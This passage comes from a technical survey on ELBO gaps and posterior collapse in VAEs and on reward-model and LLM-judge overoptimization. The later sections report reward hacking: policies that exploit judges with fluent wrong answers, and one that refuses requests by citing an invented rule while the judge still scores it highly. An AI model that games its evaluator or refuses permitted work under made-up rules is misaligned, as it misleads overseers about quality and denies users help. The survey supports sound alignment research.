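### Models that pay for the fit, and attempts at correction

Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach (2021), in *VAE Approximation Error*, describe this pull for a broad class of encoders, including the usual factorised ones. The encoder family can exactly match the posteriors of some generative models, and the ELBO's optimum is shifted from the likelihood's optimum towards those models. Deeper networks don't enlarge that set of models. Cremer's larger decoders had smaller gaps, which is compatible with this result because none of the gaps reached zero. A reproduction study, *[Re] VAE Approximation Error*, trained an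 encoder and decoder separately, then together on the ELBO, and their reconstructions got worse after the joint training. *Failures of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* gives conditions under which learning the encoder damages the generative model, and shows that these bad solutions are global optima of the ELBO, so a better optimiser would not help.

*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) includes a small example in which z is drawn from a standard Gaussian and x is z² plus noise. For large x, the true posterior over z has two peaks, near √x and −√x. The decoder was a cubic polynomial, which can represent z² exactly, but when trained with a Gaussian encoder it learned a mostly linear function. A linear decoder has Gaussian posteriors, which the encoder can match, but it can produce only a Gaussian distribution of x, and the true distribution is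 strongly skewed.

Even this loss is partly due to the small decoder. A function that rises steadily with z can produce exactly the same distribution of x as z² does, and its posterior has one peak instead of two. A neural decoder could learn such a function and lose little. As a remedy, Premkumar and Lucioni replace the Gaussian encoder with a diffusion model, which builds a complicated distribution in many small steps, and alternate between training it and training the decoder. They present this as a proof of concept and don't claim that it beats standard encoders.

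*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) uses an additional network to adjust the encoder for each input, and reports a smaller amortization gap on synthetic and image data. Rohleff and Schropp, whose reweighting method targets the likelihood directly, measured the effect of using the ELBO instead on data from 12 patients who had taken the drug theophylline. The Gaussian family's approximation gap was 0.06 nats in total, and the parameters that maximise the ELBO matched the maximum-likelihood ones to three digits. With an actual encoder network, the ELBO method's final log-likelihood was 0.14 nats lower than the reweighted method's. Their decoder is a pharmacological formula with eight adjustable parameters, and its posteriors are already almost Gaussian.

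In *Beyond Diagonal Covariance*, Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues (2025) ask when an image decoder's latent variables can have perpendicular effects everywhere. A decoder with d latent variables traces out a d-dimensional surface in the space of images, and the effects are perpendicular when the variables form a grid on that surface whose lines always cross at right angles. They argue that such a grid can fail to exist from three dimensions on. But their proof considers only grid lines along particular directions, and geometers have shown that a small enough patch of a smooth three-dimensional surface always has a suitable grid. The obstacle begins at four dimensions, where the four coordinates must meet six right-angle conditions. With 50 latent variables, there are 1,225 conditions. Even where a grid exists, using it can change how the prior's probability is spread over the surface,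 and so change the likelihood.

Sorrenson and colleagues then built a model called FIVE, which derives a full covariance matrix from the encoder's Jacobian with little extra computation. They compared it with an ordinary VAE and with a VAE whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix directly. The table gives average log-likelihoods on test images over three runs. These are log densities over continuous pixel values, which is why they are positive and not comparable with Cremer's figures.

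| Data and network | Diagonal VAE | Full-covariance VAE | FIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 729.8 | 732.2 | 774.4 |
| MNIST, larger | 935.7 | 770.2 | 1115.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2389.5 | 2388.0 | 2412.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 2680.4 | 2531.2 | 2684.4 |

FIVE's advantage is large on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with the larger network it is within the variation between runs. The more flexible posterior is unlikely to explain the advantage alone, because the ordinary full-covariance VAE has the same flexibility, yet it did about as well as the diagonal VAE with small networks and worse with larger ones. FIVE also uses a modified training loss, and a related model without the VAE's encoder term scored 1116.3 on MNIST with the larger network. Sorrenson and colleagues attribute both VAEs' low scores in that setting mainly to posterior collapse, but leave open why the full-covariance VAE was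 especially prone to it.

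## Autoencoders that stop using their latent variables

Sorrenson and colleagues blamed some of their low scores on posterior collapse, in which a VAE closes its gap by not using its latent variables. The decoder models the data without z, and the encoder outputs the prior for every input. Collapse can affect all the latent variables or only some.

### How a useless encoder becomes exact

If the decoder ignores z, then p(x|z) is the same for every z and equals p(x). Bayes' rule gives

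p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x) = p(z)

so the true posterior is the prior. An encoder that outputs the prior for every input is then exact, the gap is zero, and the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. None of this depends on how well the decoder fits the data.

In the earlier one-parameter model, the average of x² is 2. If the decoder can also scale z by a weight w, x is wz plus noise of variance s². At the best fit from that example, w = 1 and s² = 1, the log-likelihood is −1.7655 nats per observation, and x carries 0.35 nats of information about z. With w = 0 and s² = 2, x has the same distribution and therefore the same likelihood, but carries no information about z. With w = 0 and s² = 1, the log-likelihood falls to −1.9189. The gap is zero in both collapsed models, though only the first fits the data as well as possible. In both, the encoder's distribution is as wide as the prior, which is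 the correct width.

A collapsed model can have a higher ELBO than a model that uses z, even when their likelihoods are equal. With the too-narrow encoder from the earlier example, the model that uses z has an ELBO of −1.8209. The collapsed model with s² = 2 reaches −1.7655 because its encoder only has to copy the prior. Using a latent variable therefore raises the ELBO only if it improves the likelihood by more than the encoder's error.

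The ELBO can also be written as

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from the encoder's z. The second, called the rate, penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The rate is distinct from the gap, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior. In a collapsed model, the rate and the gap are both zero.

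### Sentence models that can do without a latent variable

Text models made the problem well known. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted one latent vector to capture properties of a whole sentence, such as its style, topic and syntax. Their encoder and decoder were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The decoder predicted each word from the latent vector and the previous words. In almost every run of the plain version of this model, the rate went to zero.

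Such a decoder doesn't need z, because any distribution over sentences can be written as

p(sentence) = p(word 1) · p(word 2 | word 1) · p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) · …

The image decoders of early VAEs predicted each pixel independently given z, so they could produce the correlation between neighbouring pixels only through z. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) proves more generally that a model that ignores z can match the data perfectly if and only if the data satisfy the independence assumptions that the decoder still makes without z. A word-by-word decoder makes no such assumptions, so it can match the data perfectly while ignoring z.

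To keep the latent vector in use, Bowman and colleagues gradually raised the weight on the rate from zero to one and hid some of the previous words from the decoder during training. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, an ordinary recurrent language model had a test log-likelihood of −100 per sentence, while their VAE had an ELBO of −101 and a rate of only 2. Because the ELBO is a lower bound, the VAE's true log-likelihood may have been as good as the language model's. When the decoders saw no previous words, the language model's log-likelihood fell to −135 and the VAE's ELBO fell to −125, with a rate of 15. The latent vector carried much information only when the decoder couldn't get it from earlier words.

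### The bound, the encoder or the likelihood

Researchers first attributed posterior collapse to the bound, because the rate pulls the encoder toward the prior. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny et al., 2019) attributes it to the order in which the encoder and decoder learn. At the start of training, z and x are nearly independent under both networks. The likelihood then pushes the decoder to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder doesn't keep up with the true posterior, the gap grows, and the decoder can shrink it again by ignoring z.

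He and colleagues observed this in a small model with a single latent number by tracking the means of the true posteriors and of the encoder's approximate posteriors for 500 sequences. The true means spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and then the true means returned to zero too. As a remedy, they updated the encoder many times for each decoder update, usually during only the first five passes through the data. The table shows their results on held-out text from Yahoo and Yelp, averaged over five runs, in nats per text.

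| Data and training | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Gap | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, ordinary | −329.0 | −329.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Yahoo, extra encoder updates | −328.2 | −329.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Yahoo, extra updates and warm-up | −326.7 | −328.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Yelp, ordinary | −358.3 | −358.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Yelp, extra encoder updates | −356.9 | −357.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Yelp, extra updates and warm-up | −355.9 | −357.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

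On Yahoo, the extra updates raised the likelihood by 0.8 nats but widened the gap by 1.5, so the collapsed model has the higher ELBO. Combining the updates with warm-up, which gradually increases the weight on the rate, gave a model with a higher likelihood and a higher ELBO than the collapsed one. Ordinary training had therefore missed a solution with a higher ELBO, which supports the lagging-encoder account. Simply raising the encoder's learning rate didn't work. On Yelp, the model still collapsed at two and four times the normal learning rate, and training became unstable at eight times.

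Lucas and colleagues attribute collapse to the likelihood. In their linear VAE, the ELBO adds no local maxima, so any collapsed maximum must already be a maximum of the likelihood. Such maxima appear when the decoder's noise variance is fixed at too high a value. In the example above, if s² is fixed below 2, the best w² is 2 − s². If s² is fixed above 2, the noise already accounts for more variation than the data contain, and the best w is zero. If the model also learns the noise level, it can leave the collapsed maximum by lowering the noise and using the latent variable at the same time.

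They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST, counting a variable as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 percent of images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 90 percent of the variables collapsed. With it fixed at 0.01, none collapsed, but the ELBO was about −2,091 even after they retuned the variance. The best ELBO, −1,011, came from a model that learned its noise variance, and 48 percent of its variables had collapsed. The starting value of the variance still affected the result, which the linear theory doesn't predict. The theorem also doesn't generally hold for nonlinear encoders.

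Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived an exact condition for a wider class of linear models. In the VAE case, the latent variable for one direction in the data collapses when

data variance in that direction ≤ β · decoder noise variance

where β is the weight on the rate, equal to 1 in an ordinary VAE. The variance of the prior makes no difference. They also show that, at a fixed noise level, complete collapse is either the best solution or a point from which training can improve, and never a separate local optimum.

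They dispute that learning the noise level always prevents collapse, since an ordinary VAE can still collapse completely on some data. Their condition makes this a narrow exception, because it requires that no direction in the data have more variance than the learned noise. A completely collapsed model learns a noise variance equal to the average variance of the data, so the data would have to vary equally in every direction. A linear model of such data loses no likelihood by ignoring z.

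*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold to nonlinear networks. It predicts collapse when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. In a test on synthetic Gaussian data, the rate reached zero at the predicted point. But the argument concerns whether the collapsed solution is stable, and a nonlinear decoder may have a better solution even when it is. Suppose the data consist of 100 equally common patterns in perpendicular directions, each with a squared length of 80. The largest variance is 0.8, so the criterion predicts collapse at a noise variance of 1. Yet encoding which pattern occurred would add only 4.6 nats to the rate and would improve the reconstruction term by 39.6 nats.

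Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) argue in *The Usual Suspects?* that at least part of the problem comes from bad local minima in deep autoencoders themselves. Melis and colleagues list several causes that reinforce each other, including noisy gradients. Sampling z adds noise to training, and a model can remove that noise by ignoring z. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, still calls a unified explanation an open question, and proposes that the reconstruction signal fades faster than the signal from the rate term as the encoder's distribution widens.

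These accounts partly concern different questions. The linear analyses establish which solutions are best, while He and colleagues studied how training reaches a solution. Wang and Ziyin say their theory doesn't cover that process. Collapse on Yahoo was a training failure, but when the noise variance is fixed at a large value, collapse can be the correct optimum of a badly specified model.

### What the likelihood never measured

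Collapse can occur even with a perfect optimiser and an exact encoder. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data doesn't depend on z. The paper gives the example of a flexible model with a two-valued latent variable, fitted to data with two clusters. Each value of z corresponds to one cluster in one maximum-likelihood solution, but in another both values produce the whole dataset, so z carries no information. The two solutions have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood doesn't favour the first.

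In *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017), Alemi, Poole and colleagues generated data from a hidden binary variable, with noise set so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its latent variable carried only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reconstruct the data at a target rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the distribution just as well, and its latent variable carried 0.4999 nats and recovered the two hidden groups. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

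Demisse reports a similar case with a decoder that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Two models scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, a difference of less than 1 percent, but one gave its latent variables 6.2 times as much of the decoder's capacity as the other.

When a decoder adapts to its encoder, this can lower the likelihood, which is the true target. In collapse, the likelihood can be as high as possible and the gap zero, but the model still doesn't provide the useful representation its builders wanted. Neither the ELBO nor the likelihood measures whether the representation is useful, so closing the gap between them doesn't show that it is.

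Reward models can have the same problem. Suppose we define quality as the probability that an answer is correct, and a reward model estimates that probability without error. A high score still doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow the answer, because the definition of quality doesn't include clarity.

### Warm-up and information constraints

Warm-up starts training with a low weight on the rate, so the encoder can pass on information with little penalty while the decoder learns to use it. The weight then rises to one, which makes the final objective the ordinary ELBO. In experiments by He and colleagues, a ten-epoch warm-up alone still ended in collapse on both text datasets. A slower warm-up, over 100,000 updates, gave a rate of 4.3 and a log-likelihood of −327.5 on Yahoo. Lucas and colleagues found that collapse typically returned after warm-up ended.

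Keeping the weight below one permanently changes the objective. At a weight of 0.2 on Yahoo, the rate rose to 19.1 nats, but the encoder passed on only about 3.3 nats of information, and the log-likelihood fell to −332.2, below that of the collapsed model. Most of the rate came from a mismatch between the prior and the encoder's outputs over the whole dataset. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, found this mismatch in text VAEs whenever existing remedies were strong enough to prevent collapse. The model generates new sentences from samples of the prior, which may then fall in regions where the decoder had little training.

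The likelihood doesn't favor any particular amount of information in z, so some methods add a constraint or term that does. Alemi and colleagues set a target rate, and Melis and colleagues add an estimate of the information shared by x and z to the objective. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes but doesn't adopt another method, free bits, which counts each latent variable's rate as at least some minimum, so lowering the rate below that minimum doesn't improve the objective. These methods control how much information z carries but not whether it is useful, and Melis and colleagues call the amount only a proxy for performance on later tasks.

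Recent remedies also change the training loss. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a loss for reconstructing the latent variables, which works without a special network design. Demisse reduces the noise in the sampled z but calculates the rate as if the noise were unchanged. This cut the number of collapsed variables from 16 to 1 on a black-and-white version of MNIST. But the calculated rate is too low for the distribution z is now sampled from, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

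## Policies trained against a fixed reward model or judge

A VAE's decoder can make its encoder more accurate by changing the true posterior, but a frozen evaluator's error on a given finished answer stays the same throughout training. The on-policy error can change only if the policy gives a different mix of answers, as in the 90/10 example.

### Why maximisation favours overestimates

The ELBO penalises every mismatch between encoder and posterior, but the reweighted optimum gives extra weight to overrated answers. With β at 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.3 multiplies its weight by about 20, and underrating it by 0.3 divides its weight by the same factor.

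Suppose the quality and error of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are independent and Gaussian, with variances σ² and τ². The reweighted optimum then raises average quality by σ²/β and average error by τ²/β, and leaves both variances unchanged. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.25, a fifth of any gain in average score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for answers selected by their score.

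In this Gaussian case the evaluator's scores overstate true quality, but quality never falls. Quality can fall only if the highest scores come mainly from errors. Suppose the starting policy gives ordinary answers (true quality 0.5) 90 percent of the time, good answers (0.8) 9 percent of the time, and impressive but wrong answers (0.1) 1 percent of the time. The evaluator scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the impressive wrong answers a 1.

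| Policy | Impressive wrong answers | Average score | Average quality | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.532 | 0.523 | 0.009 |
| β = 0.2 | 9% | 0.628 | 0.551 | 0.077 |
| β = 0.1 | 35% | 0.806 | 0.488 | 0.319 |
| β = 0.05 | 86% | 0.970 | 0.200 | 0.770 |

The evaluator's average error on the starting policy's answers is below 0.01, so it would do extremely well on an ordinary accuracy test. Mild optimisation helps because good answers add more quality than wrong ones remove. Stronger optimisation then leads the policy to the one kind of answer that the evaluator scores very inaccurately.

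Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item. They offer a proof that, for a class of methods that includes this reweighting, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because if quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, the average can do the same. The result holds if quality, averaged over the answers at each score, changes direction at most once as the score increases, as it does in the example above.

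### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022 with GPT-3 models. Measuring true quality would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one the gold model scored higher. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

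They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the output distribution a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

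reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves start at zero, rise to a peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

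Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at the starting point, where it probably doesn't hold. They never found a good formula for the proxy scores, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d. They had set the average difference between proxy and gold scores to zero for the starting policy, so this difference kept growing as the proxy scores rose.

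Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores.

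In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold score, so the difference between them was larger. The penalty affected the gold score much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the falling part of the curves. The paper attributes the fall mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

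One example from Gao and colleagues also shows how far a gold score can be from the truth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, and they say it leaves out the mismatch between those labels and what people want.

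### What later gold-model studies found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, answers have independent Gaussian qualities with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

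where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part of the bound agrees with the Gaussian example above. At KL divergence K, that example's policy gains σ²√(2K)/√(σ² + τ²) in quality, which reaches σ√(2K) only when the evaluator makes no errors. The other part means that data can run out first. A policy that moves further than about log(pM) has no information left to justify the move.

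They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak score grew in line with √log M, which increases by only 40 percent over that range. This formula fitted far better than one proportional to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, it fitted barely better than log M, explaining 99.2 percent of the variation compared with 99.0 percent. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

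In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained three policies against these fine-tuned judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

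When the judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, both scores rose. But the researchers read more than 100 outputs of one such policy and found that it no longer answered requests. It refused them, citing an invented rule against them, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behavior. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6 percent on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2 percent.

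The gold score was misleading because the gold judge shared the training judge's error. It made the reasoning judges look like a reliable guide to quality and made quality appear to have risen, when neither was true. An evaluator's measured error can become small when the reference used to measure it has the same weakness.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was also a poor predictor of what would happen in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, using written criteria, had an agreement score of 89.7 with the gold judge, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 89.3. Yet gold scores fell for policies trained against the first judge and rose for those trained against the second. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in mathematics, where model-based checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed tests but easier to exploit in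 training.

### Judges checked against answer keys

Problems with known answers allow a more direct measurement, because the answer key doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the average signed error is

share of wrong answers × false-positive rate − share of correct answers × false-negative rate

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

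Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked the false-positive rate throughout training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The frozen judges received a problem and a solution but no reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers. The policies were trained without a KL penalty using GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

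The table shows four of the 12 combinations. The false-positive rates compare the start with steps 101 to 150. The other columns compare the start with step 150, on 200 held-out problems.

| Policy | Judge | False-positive rate | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.449 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.265 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
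| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.161 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.218 → 0.54 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by 0.24 at the start and by 0.66 at step 150. The gap came from ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

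*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift of probability toward answers that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. The runs with the weaker judges fit this definition. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the overrating grew but accuracy stayed level.

As a control, Wang replaced the judge with the answer key. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges were the reason it did not improve when trained against them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it may have had little to learn from this recipe under any reward.

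The larger policy's sampled training answers rose from 51 to 74 percent correct under the 3-billion-parameter judge. At step 50, randomly sampled answers to held-out problems had improved by 23 points, but answers that used the most probable token at each step had improved by only 3.5, within the margin of error. The policy was mostly giving its usual best answer more consistently, which can easily be mistaken for learning. Whether quality rose depends on how the policy is sampled.

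Judges that were better at separating correct from wrong answers at the start tended to drift less. The rank correlation between this initial ability and final drift was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone did not reliably predict drift across model families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the false-positive rate rose by 37 to 85 percent of the distance from its starting value to 1.

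*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same pattern when a policy trained by self-play against a judge without reference answers. The judge's false-positive rate rose, while the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The paper also derives a limit for judges that solve each problem independently and accept only answers that match their own. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems, however persuasive the answers become.

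The pattern also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a judged score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying phrases that the judge favoured.

### A judge whose error stayed flat

Agnihotri and Kapoor got a different result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026). Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Given a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options and then apply a two-parameter correction. They fitted the correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training.

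The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics problems. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, or 25,600 answers per run. The four runs differed only in the reward. The first used the new judge, the second used the ordinary next-token probabilities of the judge's underlying 27-billion-parameter model, the third used the answer key, and the fourth used a coin flip. The researchers checked every answer against the key in all four runs, but only the third run used the result for training. The accuracy column shows accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 held-out problems.

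| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | On-policy signed error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | | |
| Same backbone, ordinary readout | 75.5% | −0.09 to −0.13 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | −0.04 to −0.06 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 0 | 0 |

The calibrated judge slightly underrated the policy's answers on average, and this barely changed over 100 steps. Accuracy rose as much as it did with the answer key. The coin-flip control matters because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The policy trained against the judge beat the one trained on coin flips by 4.0 points (95 percent interval 2.05 to 6.05).

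Solutions grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew to 1,049 under the answer key too, so the growth is weak evidence that the policy was exploiting a preference for length. The gain also seems to be more than the kind of consistency Wang found, because the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts rose from 85.2 to 88.4 percent, compared with 85.8 percent after coin-flip training.

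Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The ordinary readout had nearly twice the calibration error, but its policy scored only 1.3 points lower, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain this. It compares answers to the same problem, so an error that raises or lowers all eight scores equally has no effect. Training depends on whether the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones. When only one answer in eight was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3 percent of the time and the ordinary readout 52.3 percent, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. In 57 percent of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. If correctness is the measure of quality, any difference in score within those groups was error.

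Errors of opposite sign also cancel in the average. In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at the start. The judge's average probability of correctness on these problems was 0.28, while 17 percent of answers were correct, a signed error of +0.11. The judge had not changed, but its correction had been fitted to answers to problems of mixed difficulty. The 1,758 problems make up 31 percent of the full training set. If the judge overrated answers to them by the same amount in the main run, it must have underrated answers to the other problems by about 0.12 to produce an overall error near −0.05.

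The reward in the hard-problem run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first mistake. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. The policy still improved to 74.1 percent on MATH500. Training with the answer key raised it to 75.3 percent, but with a single run of each, that difference is within the noise. The share of wrong answers that the judge rated as correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent throughout, so the overrating came from the choice of problems, not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

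Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. Each result comes from a single training run, on mathematics only, and re-evaluating one checkpoint changed its score by about a point. The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

### Why error grew in some runs and not in others

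Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because Wang's judges were calibrated too and the error still grew. Wang fitted a two-parameter correction to each judge using answers from the policies before training, which were a closer match to the trained policies' answers than the ones Agnihotri and Kapoor took from other models. Such a correction changes what the scores mean on average but not how the judge ranks answers, so a wrong answer that the judge scores above a correct one still earns the policy more reward.

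More plausibly, the larger judge overrated fewer answers, which left fewer for the policy to find. On the policy's answers during training, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.956. For the best of Wang's judges, this probability started at 0.885. The difference fits Wang's finding that better discrimination is associated with less drift. But the studies also used different problems, policies and learning rates, and Agnihotri and Kapoor applied a small KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

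A run of 100 steps may also be too short. In Wang's experiments, the false-positive rate typically rose 30 percent of the way from its starting value to 1 within 50 steps, for every combination of policy and judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor's logs would have shown drift on that scale. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the deceptive refusals rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a run of 100 steps would have missed the increase.

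In Gao's experiments, the error grew while true quality, as measured by the gold model, rose and then fell. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the error stayed flat while quality rose. Neither shows the pattern of the VAE examples, in which the error shrinks and the true target doesn't improve. That pattern would require the policy to give fewer answers that the judge scores wrongly, but maximising the score steers it away only from those that the judge underrates.

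*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) identifies a case where this could happen. It finds that the judge's errors that carry over to the policy in general form are systematic false negatives, where the judge rejects a recognisable kind of correct answer. The policy learns to refuse where the judge was uncertain. Once the policy stops giving those correct answers, the judge's errors on them drop out of the on-policy average, so the judge appears more accurate even though the policy has lost correct answers.

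## Rewards that subtract the evaluator's uncertainty

Training on a raw score favours answers that the evaluator overrates. One defence is to lower the reward for answers whose scores the evaluator is unsure about:

penalised reward = mean score − k · uncertainty

Here k is a number that the developer chooses. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a lower confidence bound. Since the mean score is true quality plus signed error,

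gap = true quality − penalised reward = k · uncertainty − signed error

If the evaluator never overrates an answer by more than k times its uncertainty, the gap can't be negative. The penalised reward then never exceeds quality, just as the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. Unlike a raw score, the penalised reward also gives the policy an incentive to move to answers for which the evaluator's uncertainty is lower.

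### A safe answer and a bold one

In this example, a policy chooses between a safe answer, with a mean score of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and a bold answer, with a mean score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.30. With k at 1, the penalised rewards are 0.55 for the safe answer and 0.50 for the bold one, so training favours the safe answer. The table compares a policy that gives each answer half the time with one that gives only the safe answer, for two possible values of the bold answer's true quality. The safe answer's true quality is 0.60 in both cases.

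| | Even mix | Safe answer only |
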